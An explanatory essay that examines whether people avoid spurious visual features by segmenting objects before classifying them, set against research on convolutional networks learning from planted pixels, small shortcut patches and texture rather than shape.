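# Do people avoid spurious visual features by segmenting objects before classifying them?

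## The hypothesis and the terms needed to test it

Object recognition is the ability to tell from an image what kind of thing it shows. People can do this, and so, in a sense, can convolutional networks, which are computer programs that learn the task from labelled photographs. But a network and a person can reach the same answer from very different parts of the picture. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, trained networks on photographs from ten categories after changing one pixel in each photograph so that the pixel's position and colour correlated with the category. A network trained this way labels a picture "aeroplane" because of the pixel, whereas a person looks at the aeroplane. If the same pixel is put into a picture of a horse, the network will tend to label that picture "aeroplane" too, although the pixel is one of 50,176 and a person would probably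 never notice it.

One proposed explanation, called the segment-first hypothesis here, is that people ignore spurious low-level features because they separate an object from its surroundings before they classify it. A low-level feature is a property computable from a few pixels or from local statistics, such as one pixel's colour or a fine noise pattern. A feature is diagnostic if it predicts the category in a given set of images. It is spurious if it is diagnostic in the training images but is not part of what makes something a member of the category. For example, wings are diagnostic of aeroplanes, while the planted pixel was both diagnostic and spurious.

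The hypothesis bundles together four claims:

1. Networks classify images by spurious low-level features.
2. People do not.
3. People segment an image before they classify what is in it.
4. People ignore spurious features because they segment first.

The causal claim at the end of the list can be true only if the two before it are, but it doesn't follow from them. People might segment objects before classifying them but be unaffected by stray pixels for another reason, such as poor sensitivity to fine detail.

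### Segmentation, figure and ground, and classification

Segmentation divides an image into regions that belong to separate objects or to the background. This is difficult because only some of the many borders in an image are the edges of objects. Peterson and Kimchi (2013) explain in *Perceptual Organization in Vision* that the visual system has to distinguish these edges from the borders of shadows and painted patterns.

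Segmenting an image also requires deciding which side of an edge the edge belongs to. The region that the edge shapes is the figure, and the region that seems to continue behind it is the ground. Peterson and Kimchi illustrate the problem with a banister. The turned wooden posts are symmetrical, and so are the gaps between them, yet people see shaped posts in front of an unshaped background. Cutting the picture along its edges would separate the posts from the gaps but wouldn't show that the posts are the objects.

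Classification, or categorisation, assigns an image or an object to a category such as "dog". It is easily confused with two related tasks, detection and identification. Grill-Spector's *The functional organization of the ventral visual pathway* distinguishes detecting whether an object is present, categorising it as a bird or a car, and identifying the bird as a pigeon. The segment-first hypothesis is about categorisation.

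### What "before" can mean

In a strict sequence, classification begins only after segmentation has finished and passed on one completed region. The stages might also overlap. In what psychologists call a cascade, classification starts from an unfinished segmentation and improves as the segmentation does, but signals still run only from segmentation to classification. Signals might also run both ways, so that a partial guess at the category changes the segmentation while it is still under way.

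Vecera and O'Reilly (2000), in *Graded Effects in Hierarchical Figure-Ground Organization*, defend a model in which one layer of simulated units settles which region is figure. This layer sends activity to layers that store known objects, and those layers send activity back from the start of each trial. Neither process has to finish before the other. Figure-ground processing comes first in the architecture because its layer is closer to the incoming image, but that does not make it first in time. Vecera and O'Reilly say that, for a system like this, it is not useful to ask which process comes first in time.

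The weaker the sense in which people segment "before" they classify, the less the order can protect them from spurious features. In a strict sequence with a perfect segmentation, a pixel in the sky cannot affect the classification of an aeroplane, because the sky is removed before classification starts. If the stages overlap, the pixel is still in the early input and could bias the classification before the object's region is settled. If segmentation and classification influence each other, the pixel could in principle bias the first guess and, through that guess, the segmentation as well.

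### What a convolutional network computes

A convolutional network (CNN) applies filters to an image, and a filter is just a small grid of weights. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Here are two 3×3 filters and two patches of a grey image, where higher numbers mean brighter pixels:

```
edge filter     dot filter      patch A         patch B
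-1  0  1        -1 -1 -1        10 10 90        50 50 50
-1  0  1        -1  8 -1        10 10 90        50 90 50
-1  0  1        -1 -1 -1        10 10 90        50 50 50
```

Patch A contains a vertical border between dark and bright, and the edge filter responds strongly to it, giving (3 × 90) − (3 × 10) = 240. On patch B, which is uniform apart from one bright pixel, the filter's left and right columns cancel and the result is 0. The dot filter gives (8 × 90) − (8 × 50) = 320 on patch B and (8 × 10) − 320 = −240 on patch A. CNNs commonly set negative responses to zero before passing them on.

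The network slides each filter over the whole image with the same weights, which produces a map of where the filter responded and how strongly. Later layers filter those maps in turn, so their units cover larger areas and can respond to combinations of features, such as a corner, a striped texture or possibly a wing. The final layer uses these responses to compute a score for each category. AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 pixels square and covering three colour channels. Some of them resemble the edge detectors of early visual cortex. Others, as Malhotra and colleagues point out, look unlike anything researchers have observed there.

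In older computer vision, engineers chose the features and the program learned only how to get from features to categories. A CNN usually learns "end-to-end", which means it is given raw pixels and category labels, and training adjusts every weight in between to reduce an error. Malhotra and colleagues used the cross-entropy error, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This error is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99.

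This calculation has no term for where in the image the evidence lay or whether it belonged to the object. Any change to the weights that raises *p* counts as an improvement. If one pixel goes with the label in every training image, a filter that detects the pixel raises *p*, perhaps more reliably than a filter for wings, since wings change with the viewpoint and sometimes fall outside the frame. Once *p* is close to 1, the error can hardly fall further, so training does little more to make the network learn about wings. Malhotra and colleagues likewise conclude from their experiments that their networks came to rely on features according to how well those features predicted the category. A network might still develop responses that distinguish objects from backgrounds, but only if they help it predict the labels.

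### Where a feature lies and what kind it is

Discussions of spurious features often fail to distinguish where a feature is from what kind of feature it is. A feature can lie inside or outside the object's outline, and it can be a pixel, a texture, a part or a whole shape. Segmentation selects features by location. For example, an ideal mask (a map of the pixels that belong to the object) could blank out everything in a photograph except an aeroplane.

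| Kind of feature | Outside the outline | Inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | in the sky: goes | on the wing: stays |
| Texture | cloud: goes | riveted metal: stays |
| Part | wheel of a fuel truck: goes | tail fin: stays |
| Whole shape | control tower: goes | the aeroplane's own shape: stays |

In every row, the mask removes what is listed in the middle column but not what is listed in the right-hand column. A classifier that relies more on texture than on shape can still do so after masking, because the aeroplane's own texture remains.

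Segmentation would only partly remove two of the features that Malhotra and colleagues planted in their pictures. They drew the pixel's position from a spread around a typical point for each category, without regard to the object's outline, so an ideal mask would delete the pixel from some pictures and keep it in others. Another feature was noise that turned pixels black or white at a rate fixed for each category, between about 3 and 6 per cent. If an aeroplane covering 10,000 pixels is cut out, about 300 of those pixels will carry noise at the lowest rate and about 600 at the highest, which is easily enough to tell the two rates apart. Segmentation would therefore offer next to no protection against this noise, and if people ignore it, something other than segmentation has to explain why.

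Object masks do help when the misleading feature is in the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports substantial gains from masks on several standard tests with misleading backgrounds, provided the system can pick out the right object. But masks also remove the surroundings, which often contain useful information. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) compares networks that receive only the object with networks that receive the full image, and finds that the object-only networks do worse on ordinary pictures but better when the background is unusual.

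Measurements can also mix up place and kind. Shape bias is the tendency to classify by shape when shape and another cue point to different categories, so it concerns kind. But *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) notes that the background is irrelevant in tests of children, and argues that tests of networks should match this. Shape bias also varied with the size of the object. In one experiment, the models' shape bias was between 90 and 100 per cent when the shapes were a fifth of their original size, and between 60 and 100 per cent for the largest shapes. A single figure for a network's shape bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the picture was laid out.

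### Where the idea comes from

The Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin described figure and ground in 1915. Late nineteenth-century theorists had held that people divide a scene the way they have divided similar scenes before. The Gestalt psychologists, who studied how perception forms wholes, responded with displays that people organise without help from memory, and inferred that this organising must happen before memory comes into play. Peterson and Kimchi point out that this does not follow, because people may be able to segment without past experience and still use it whenever they have it.

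Marr (1982) is the name most often mentioned in connection with this hypothesis, but his theory in *Vision* fits it only partly. The theory first describes changes of brightness in the image, then the depth and orientation of the visible surfaces, and then the object's shape as a three-dimensional model. Knowledge of particular objects enters only at the late stage, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational models of vision*. This order resembles segmenting before classifying. However, Marr gave segmentation, or dividing an image into regions, as an example of a problem that researchers had attacked without working out precisely what they wanted to compute. Marr and Nishihara also described recognition as matching a newly derived shape against a stored collection, and they allowed the match to supply constraints for extracting further information from the image,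 so information flowed both ways to a limited extent.

Vecera and O'Reilly nevertheless count Marr among the theorists who put figure-ground organisation before recognition, along with Wallach, Neisser, Kosslyn and Biederman (whose recognition-by-components theory describes objects as arrangements of simple solid parts). They say this order rests on logical grounds, since the visual system must presumably organise an image before anyone can recognise the objects in it. Grill-Spector sets out a related argument from efficiency. Most regions of an image do not correspond to any object, so it would make sense to compare a region with stored objects only if an earlier step had selected it as a candidate. Peterson disputed the order from the early 1990s, citing evidence that people tend to see familiar shapes as figures.

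The logical and efficiency arguments both give reasons to segment first, but neither concerns spurious features. A visual system that segments first could still misclassify an object because of a misleading texture on the object itself.

### What would count as evidence

One can test whether a network relies on a feature by changing the feature and leaving the object alone. If a pixel planted in one category's pictures is moved to another category's and the network's answers change to match, the network was using the pixel. If accuracy stays the same, it wasn't. A planted pixel shows only that networks can learn to use spurious features. Testing whether ordinarily trained networks do so requires features that occur in ordinary photographs. Malhotra and colleagues say that popular image collections may well contain spurious features like the ones they planted, and they do not claim that CNNs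 are unable to use shape.

People should get the same test, but with features they can detect when asked to. If people cannot see a feature, their failure to use it does not show that they ignore it, and Malhotra and colleagues describe their own pixel as nearly invisible to the naked eye. If people learned to sort pictures by a detectable feature and stopped using the object's shape, that would weaken the claim about human robustness. The claim would also be weaker if people's choices shifted under adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image computed to alter a network's classification. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that such perturbations can influence people too.

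Timing is the natural evidence for the order of segmentation and classification. If people segment first in the strict sense, then at some brief exposure they should be able to tell that an object is there without knowing what it is. Grill-Spector describes a test of this prediction that showed pictures for 17 to 167 milliseconds, each followed immediately by a second pattern to cut short its processing (backward masking). Accuracy at detecting objects and accuracy at categorising them rose almost together as exposure lengthened. This counts against a strict sequence with a noticeable gap between the stages, but much less against a cascade or two-way interaction. It also leaves open whether people must find an object's outline to report seeing "an object".

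The causal claim is the hardest to test, because people could segment first and also ignore spurious features without one causing the other. Interfering with segmentation would be a better test. If people begin to rely on background features once the object becomes hard to separate from its surroundings, segmentation was probably helping them ignore those features. Robustness without segmentation would be evidence against the claim. Malhotra and colleagues found some robustness in a network that had no segmentation step. When they replaced its first layer with fixed edge filters modelled on early visual cortex, it depended far less on the planted pixel. For people, Malhotra et al. (2022), in *Feature blindness*, favour another explanation, that existing biases constrain what people learn about new objects.

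A sharper experiment would keep the kind of feature the same and change only its place. One group of people would see a visible, diagnostic feature on the object, and another group would see it beside the object. If segmentation explains human robustness, people should miss the feature beside the object and pick up the one on it. If they ignore both, something else must protect them, at least from features on the object. The first result would not by itself show that people segment before they classify, because people who simply attend to the object might show the same pattern whichever process came first.

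## Single pixels and small patches: what networks and people learn

Malhotra and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 6,000 pictures in each of ten categories. They enlarged every picture from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels (50,176 in total) and then added their pixel. It might be greenish and near the top left in aeroplane pictures, for instance, and reddish and near the middle in horse pictures.

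They trained two widely used CNNs, VGG-16 (16 layers) and ResNet-101 (101 layers), on these pictures. Both networks had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, so they began with features useful for recognising real objects. Networks that began with random weights gave similar results.

### Same, Diff and NoPix

The test pictures were new to the networks and came in three conditions. Each picture had a pixel typical of its own category (Same), a pixel typical of another category (Diff), or no added pixel (NoPix).

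High accuracy in Same shows only that a network has learned the task, because the pixel and the object both indicate the right answer. In Diff they indicate different answers, so a network that relies on the pixel will do worse. NoPix measures how well the network classifies the object when there is no pixel.

Accuracy well below chance in Diff shows that a network is using the pixel. Guessing among ten categories would give an accuracy of about 10 per cent. A network that is right much less often must be using a feature that indicates a wrong category, and the pixel is the only thing in the picture that does so systematically. Accuracy of about 10 per cent would be harder to interpret, since a network might also score that if the odd combination of a horse and an aeroplane's pixel had disrupted its classification.

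Both networks were almost perfect in Same, at or below chance in Diff, and close to chance in NoPix. ResNet-101 did somewhat better in NoPix, so it had probably learned something about the rest of the picture. Several standard regularisation methods, which usually help a network generalise to new pictures, didn't change these results. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported by Malhotra and Bowers (2019) in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, every picture of a category had exactly the same pixel, and accuracy in Diff was zero.

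Some of the loss of accuracy in NoPix may occur because the networks never saw pictures without the planted feature in training. In another experiment, Malhotra and colleagues brightened or darkened each picture by an amount typical of its category, with a little random noise added. The networks did worse when this change was missing than when it was typical of the wrong category.

These experiments, which use a planted pixel to test what a network will learn if the training pictures allow it, also differ from the better-known "one-pixel attack", which exploits what a network has already learned. Malhotra and Bowers report that Su, Vargas and Kouichi searched for a single pixel that would cause an error in networks trained on unaltered photographs, and found one for 68 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures and 41 per cent of ImageNet pictures.

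### Experience with unaltered pictures

People might look at the object in a new set of pictures because they have seen aeroplanes and horses before. Malhotra and colleagues tested whether the same kind of experience would stop a network from relying on an added pixel. They trained VGG-16 on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures until it was right about 90 per cent of the time, including in Diff, where the unfamiliar pixel made no difference. They then added a pixel to each of the same pictures and continued training. Accuracy in Diff fell to 0. Accuracy in NoPix fell almost to chance, so the network had also lost most of what it had learned about the objects. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task overwrites what it learned on an old one.

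Learning about other objects at the same time didn't stop VGG-16 from relying on the pixels either. When only three of the ten categories had a pixel, it classified the other seven with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, evidently from the pictures themselves, but its accuracy on the three altered categories dropped below chance when their pixels were missing. This is probably because images without a pixel had always belonged to the seven unaltered categories in training, so the network learned to use the absence of a pixel as a sign of those categories.

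Because a pixel present in every picture may be an unrealistically good cue, Malhotra and colleagues left it out of some training pictures. When 90 per cent of the training pictures had the pixel, accuracy in NoPix was about 70 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for a network that had never seen the pixel. Accuracy improved as the pixel became rarer, but it had not fully recovered even when only 70 per cent of the pictures had one. When the pixel was present, it always indicated the right answer, so the network could classify those pictures from the pixel alone and had to learn about the objects from the remaining pictures.

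*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar result with a larger feature in a single category. The researchers added a coloured square to the lower right corner of varying proportions of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a small CNN from scratch for each proportion. As the proportion increased, the CNNs became worse at recognising dogs without the square and ships with it.

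### Replications in other networks

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) planted pixels to make published photographs useless to anyone who trained a network on them without permission. They kept the CIFAR-10 pictures at 32×32. For each category, they searched every position and eight extreme colours for the pixel that would change the pictures most, and most consistently, then added it to every training picture in that category. ResNet-18, a CNN, classified 94.0 per cent of clean test pictures correctly after ordinary training, but only 15.6 per cent after training with the added pixels.

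The pixels did almost no damage to the pictures, and a ResNet-18 trained on clean pictures still classified the altered training pictures with 99.5 per cent accuracy. The network trained with the pixels had the same evidence about the objects but failed to learn from it. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because training changes the weights in small steps and tends to end at a nearby solution, and a rule based on one pixel seems to be nearer than a rule based on objects. When training accuracy first reached 90 per cent, the weights had moved much less from their starting values in the network trained with the pixels than in one trained on clean pictures.

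Two small vision transformers tested by Wu and colleagues had the same weakness as CNNs. These models divide an image into patches and compute how much each patch should influence the others. Their accuracy on clean pictures fell from 87–89 per cent to about 18 per cent.

A more recent paper, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025), suggests that transformers may be even more vulnerable. Suhail and Sethi added a white square of 4×4 pixels to pictures from four standard collections, in a different place for each category. They then trained CNNs, vision transformers and simpler fully connected networks on these pictures. All three were almost perfect when the test pictures had the square and much worse when they didn't, but the gap was largest for the transformers and smallest for the CNNs. Training in smaller steps reduced the reliance on the square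 in all three.

I would not conclude much from the ranking, because the square was the same for every category and only its location indicated the category. A CNN applies the same filters across the whole image, which probably makes location harder for it to use than colour. The networks and pictures were also small, and Suhail and Sethi leave larger models and naturally occurring shortcuts to future work.

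### Confident answers from 5 per cent of a picture

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained on ordinary photographs, and removed pixels instead of adding them. They looked for a minimal set of pixels that would keep the network's probability for its chosen category at or above a threshold, such as 0.99, when all the other pixels were blanked out. Their procedure repeatedly blanks out the pixel whose loss lowers that probability least, until only the most important pixels remain.

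Carter and colleagues kept 5 per cent of each CIFAR-10 picture, or about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. A ResNet-18 trained on whole pictures classified these reduced pictures with 94.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.2 per cent for whole pictures. When the 5 per cent consisted of random pixels, the network's accuracy was 10 per cent, which is chance. To a person, the selected pixels look like scattered dots. Four people classified 100 of the reduced pictures and were right 19.2 per cent of the time on average, whereas people are right about 94 per cent of the time on whole CIFAR-10 pictures.

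Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network treats pixels that show nothing recognisable as strong evidence for a category. They argue that the pixels carry real statistical regularities, because new networks trained only on the selected pixels classified new images reduced in the same way about as well as ordinary networks classify whole pictures. But a network that had seen the whole picture helped to choose the pixels, so the choice itself could reveal the category. Random pixels avoid this problem, and networks trained on a random 5 per cent of pixels still reached between 50 and 54 per cent accuracy. Sparse pixels in ordinary photographs therefore do predict the category, though much less well than the results with selected pixels suggest.

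Those 51 pixels are enough for a confident answer, but other parts of the picture might be enough too, so a network given the whole picture may not use only those pixels. The remnants were also specific to the network used to select them. Another ResNet-18, which differed only in its random starting weights, classified the first network's remnants with 25.8 per cent accuracy.

The same method gave similar results on ImageNet, where the network Inception v3 needed on average about 9 per cent of a picture to be 90 per cent confident. Many of those pixels lay near the borders, outside the object. Carter and colleagues found two partial remedies that do not involve segmentation. One is to average the predictions of several networks, and the other is to delete a random fifth of the pixels from every picture in training and testing. Both increased the number of pixels needed for a confident prediction.

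### The same new objects for people and networks

The comparison with people is weak in all of these studies. Carter and colleagues' four participants had no training on the remnants. Malhotra and colleagues trained only simulated networks on the pixel, and relied on earlier research for the claim that people classify by shape. Malhotra and Bowers concede that their simulations can't rule out that people also learn whatever regularity is strongest, although people would then be expected to pick up on single pixels.

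In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra et al. gave people and networks the same learning task, with features that people could see. Each picture showed an invented object on a white background. The object consisted of 30 to 55 coloured patches arranged in five straight bars (Malhotra et al. call the bars segments, which has nothing to do with segmentation). There were five categories, each with its own arrangement of bars, and this arrangement was the object's shape. Each category also had a second diagnostic feature, which differed between experiments:

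- a patch of a particular colour at a particular location
- the colour of one bar
- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole object

Twenty-five people took part in each task. On each training trial, they saw a picture for one second, chose a category and learned whether they were right. They completed 300 training trials and took a test without feedback after every 60. The tests mixed four kinds of picture. The table shows these kinds for the task in which the colour of one bar was diagnostic, with the accuracy expected from a learner who relies on only one feature.

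| Test trial | What the picture shows | Relies on shape | Relies on bar colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | shape and bar colour of the same category | high | high |
| Conflict | shape of one category, bar colour of another | high | low |
| Shape | a category's shape, no diagnostic colour | high | low |
| Non-shape | a category's bar colour, bars scattered at random | low | high |

An answer counted as correct if it matched the shape in the first three kinds of trial, or the other feature in Non-shape trials. A learner who used both features would do well in every kind of trial except Conflict, where accuracy would be intermediate.

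When shape and the other feature both predicted the category perfectly in training, people relied on shape in the tasks with a diagnostic patch, bar or patch size. They did about as well in Conflict trials as in Both trials, and their accuracy in Non-shape trials was between 20 and 24 per cent, where chance is 20 per cent. By contrast, ResNet-50, a CNN pre-trained on ImageNet, did well in Non-shape trials and poorly in Conflict trials, though it had learned something about shape in most of the tasks.

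Malhotra et al. then made shape the less reliable cue by including it in only 80 per cent of the training pictures, while the other feature indicated the correct category in all of them. ResNet-50 now relied almost entirely on the other feature. People still relied on shape in the same three tasks, and their accuracy in Non-shape trials stayed between 18 and 24 per cent.

The training trials contained enough information to learn both features. Malhotra et al. showed this with a statistical model that has no prior bias towards any feature and counts how often each feature value occurs with each category. Suppose a category has appeared 60 times, always with a red object, and there are five possible colours. The model adds one to each colour's count and estimates the probability of red in that category as (60 + 1)/(60 + 5), or about 0.94. The model learned both features in every task, which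 neither people nor ResNet-50 did.

Malhotra et al. also repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 that had already been trained to favour shape. It used shape more than before when both features were equally good predictors, but switched to the other feature when that was the better predictor. This happened even when they froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last one. The last layer can only combine what the frozen layers compute, so those layers must still have carried information about patches, colours and sizes after the shape training.

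### The missed feature was part of the object

These results are hard to reconcile with the segment-first hypothesis, because separating an object from its background cannot by itself explain why people failed to learn from the diagnostic bar. The objects stood on a plain white background, so separating them from it was easy and would have removed nothing useful. The bar was one of the five that made up the object, so it would have stayed in view even after perfect segmentation.

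Segmentation might do more than discard the background. It might also deliver the object as a single unit, which people then classify by its overall properties, paying little attention to its parts. This fits the preference for shape. But the protection would then come from how people describe an object after segmenting it, and someone who described segmented objects by their parts would not have it. The experiments also don't test whether segmentation protects people from features outside the object, since there were none to use.

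In a pilot study, Malhotra et al. highlighted one patch in a picture and asked people to click on the same position in the next picture. The typical error was a quarter of a patch's width. People could therefore perceive and remember a patch's location when they knew which patch mattered, so the problem wasn't that they couldn't see the features.

### Learning without shape

Shape might have distracted people from the other features. To test this, Malhotra et al. scattered the bars at random in every training picture, so that no shape was diagnostic, and trained ten people on each of the four remaining features. ResNet-50 learned all four. People's results depended heavily on the feature:

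| Diagnostic feature | People's accuracy (chance is 20 per cent) |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole object | 98.67 per cent |
| Average size of the patches | 52.40 per cent |
| Colour of one bar | 21.47 per cent |
| Location and colour of one patch | 17.47 per cent |

A preference for shape cannot explain the failures in the last two rows, because there was no shape to prefer. Malhotra et al. therefore describe people as functionally blind to some features that they can see.

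In a further experiment, people were told which type of feature to look for and saw two examples with it highlighted. They also had three seconds per picture and could earn a larger bonus. They still performed at chance with the patch and the bar. They knew what kind of feature mattered, but still had to learn which colour or location went with which category.

Malhotra et al. suggest that this learning exceeds people's limited cognitive resources. To discover that a red bar means category 1, a person might have to remember all five bar colours from one picture, compare them with the colours in later pictures of the same category, and eliminate those that don't recur. Doing this for five categories at once would strain visual memory. When the colour of the whole object indicates the category, there is only one colour to remember per picture. CNNs have no comparable limit and can even learn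 to sort images of random noise into a thousand arbitrary categories.

This explanation fits the order of difficulty in the table, but Malhotra et al. did not measure participants' memory or directly vary the load on it. Reducing the number of bars or categories could test the explanation. If memory is the obstacle, people should begin to learn from a bar's colour once there are few enough colours to remember.

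### How fair the comparison is

People came to the task with a lifetime of experience in which shape had usually been a good guide to what things are. Malhotra et al. accept that people's preference for shape may come from this experience. But they argue that experience alone does not explain why people kept the preference, because networks trained to prefer shape did not keep theirs when the new task favoured something else. That is reasonable as a point about these networks, but a few rounds of training on altered photographs are a poor substitute for decades of seeing and handling objects.

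People also had much less training on the task itself. They saw 300 pictures in the main experiments and 500 in the experiment without shape, while the networks went through 2,000 pictures repeatedly until their error stopped falling. Malhotra et al. acknowledge that some people might switch to the better feature with much more practice, at least for patch size. But the amount of training cannot explain the whole difference, because the networks relied more on the non-shape feature from the start of training, and no person switched features during the experiment.

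Many people relied on overall colour, which limits what one can conclude about human robustness. When colour and shape were equally good cues, 13 of the 25 people relied mainly on colour and 12 on shape. When colour was the better cue, 18 relied on colour and 7 on shape. Most people thus classified new objects by colour when it was easy to see and always right. If colour had matched the categories only by chance in the training pictures, they would have learned a spurious feature, much as a network does.

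## Parts, shape and texture in networks and people

The participants in *Feature blindness* had never seen its objects before the experiment. According to the best-known theories, people recognise familiar objects by their parts, such as handles, legs and lids, and by how those parts fit together. If so, a stray pixel may have no effect on people simply because it isn't a part. Finding the parts also seems to require some idea of where the object ends, so these theories are relevant to the segment-first hypothesis.

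### Cutting an outline at its concavities

Hoffman and Richards (1984), in *Parts of Recognition*, proposed a rule for dividing an object into parts before recognising it. Where two solid bodies run into each other, their surfaces nearly always meet in a crease that points inwards, like the one around a carrot stuck into a snowman's face. In a side view, the crease appears as a concavity, a place where the outline bends in towards the object. The rule is to cut the outline where it bends inwards most sharply.

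If an ant walks around the outline with the object always on its left, curvature measures how sharply it turns at each point, with left turns positive and right turns negative. The ant only turns left around an egg, but around the snowman it makes a sharp right turn above the carrot and another below it. Hoffman and Richards place their cuts at these points, which are called negative minima of curvature.

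If the object were on the ant's other side, every left turn would become a right turn. The parts therefore depend on which region is the figure. Rubin's drawing can be seen as a goblet or as two faces in profile, and the tip of a nose is a bulge in the face but a dent in the goblet. Someone who sees the faces cuts the contour above and below the nose, which makes the nose a part, while someone who sees the goblet cuts it at the tip of the nose, so the nose is not a part.

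### Recognising a mug

Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, built his theory of recognition around this kind of division. He called the simple parts of an object geons. A geon is the solid that a flat cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis, as when a disc moving along a straight line makes a cylinder. He distinguished geons by whether the cross-section has straight or curved edges (two options), how symmetrical it is (three), whether it stays the same size, grows, or grows and then shrinks along the axis (three), and whether the axis is straight or curved (two). That gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons.

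According to the theory, a person recognises a mug as follows:

1. The visual system finds edges where brightness, colour or texture changes abruptly. The result is something like a line drawing.
2. It divides the drawing at the concavities. The mug's outline bends sharply inwards where the handle meets the body, so the handle becomes a separate part.
3. It detects properties of the edges that rarely arise by an accident of viewpoint, such as being straight or parallel. The sides of the body are straight and parallel, and its rim is curved. The sides of the handle are parallel but curved. This can happen at the same time as the division into parts.
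4. These properties identify the body as a cylinder and the handle as a curved cylinder.
5. The visual system compares the geons and their arrangement with stored objects. A cylinder with a curved handle on its side matches a mug. If the handle arched over the top, the same two geons would match a bucket.

Colour and texture help to find edges at the start but have no role in the final comparison. A single greenish pixel would not change the mug's geons, and neither would fine noise unless it hid the edges. The theory therefore implies that people have some protection against low-level features, mostly because they describe objects by geons. Segmentation matters because cutting the mug into parts depends on knowing which side of an edge is the mug.

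Biederman supported the theory by deleting pieces of contour from line drawings. People could usually identify an object when the missing pieces were easy to fill in from the remaining edges. They mostly failed when he deleted the concavities and left edges that suggested the wrong parts. This shows that the places where parts join are important in line drawings, but it's weaker evidence about photographs, where texture and colour are available too. The theory also doesn't easily explain how people tell a dog from a wolf, since the two have much the same parts in much the same arrangement. Biederman limited it to things with definite boundaries and accepted that people recognise sand or water by their surface.

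Networks may use some of the same edge properties. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Kubilius and colleagues found that CNNs are sensitive to whether edges are parallel or converging and can classify about 40 per cent of object silhouettes.

### The smallest recognisable piece of a photograph

Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, asked how little of a photograph people need to recognise the object in it. They started with a recognisable picture and produced smaller crops and a blurrier version, each reduced by about 20 per cent. If more than half of the people shown a version could name the object, the researchers reduced that version again. They stopped at minimal recognisable images, which are pieces that most people recognised but whose further reductions most people did not.

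Recognition drops suddenly at this point. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) explains how Ullman and colleagues measured the drop. If 90 per cent of people recognise a minimal image and 20 per cent recognise a slightly reduced version, the "recognition gap" is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer models on the same images. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on precise arrangements of features that the models did not use.

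However, they had selected the images by finding where human recognition breaks down, and there was no reason to expect a model to break down at the same place. Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a network instead of people to determine which pieces were recognisable. The network was BagNet-33, whose features each cover at most 33×33 pixels. On the pieces selected this way from Ullman's pictures, its average gap was 0.99.

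I don't think the two figures are directly comparable, because 0.71 is a difference in the share of people who were right and 0.99 is a drop in one network's confidence. But the result removes the main reason for thinking that only people are so sensitive to small crops. People and networks still differ in which pieces they need. Carter and colleagues' scattered pixels are further evidence of this difference, since networks could classify them and people mostly couldn't.

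### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when an object's shape suggests one category and its surface suggests another, a case that work on parts and minimal images doesn't cover. They made pictures with this conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, using style transfer, a technique that alters a picture until its layout matches one image and its local patterns match another. They combined photographs of objects on white backgrounds with pictures of textures from the same 16 categories. For objects without a characteristic surface, such as bottles, the "texture" was a picture of many bottles crowded together.

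Ten people saw these pictures for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), followed by a noise pattern. They then clicked one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said there was no right answer. Four CNNs trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures.

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

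Of the 1,280 pictures, 80 had a shape and texture from the same category, which left 1,200 in which the two conflicted. Suppose a network answers with the shape's category for 240 of these, the texture's category for 560 and some other category for 400. Shape bias excludes the 400 other answers, so the network's shape bias is 240 ÷ (240 + 560), or 30 per cent.

| Who classified the pictures | Shape bias |
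|---|---|
| People | 95.9 per cent |
| AlexNet | 42.9 per cent |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 per cent |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 per cent |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 per cent |

Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore the shapes and answer by texture. These people still showed a substantial shape bias, so the preference is hard to suppress. This test differs from the one in *Feature blindness*, where people failed to learn planted features, because the elephant skin was already familiar and the task required no learning.

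### Networks can learn to prefer shape

The same paper shows that a CNN's architecture does not force it to prefer texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, local texture no longer predicts the category, but large shapes mostly remain. Training on it raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent.

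To check that the repainting had removed useful local patterns, they trained a network whose features cover only 9×9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the right category for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10 per cent of the repainted ones. A full ResNet-50 reached 79 per cent on the repainted pictures. Tiny patches are evidently enough to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures fairly well, so training on those pictures does little to make a network learn larger shapes.

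A stronger shape bias did not by itself make the network more robust overall. On a standard test with 15 kinds of image damage, where lower scores are better, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.7 and the one trained only on repainted pictures scored 77.3. The second network did better on noise but worse on several kinds of blur. Training on both ordinary and repainted pictures lowered the score to 69.3. A network can also lose its shape bias in later training, as one did in *Feature blindness*.

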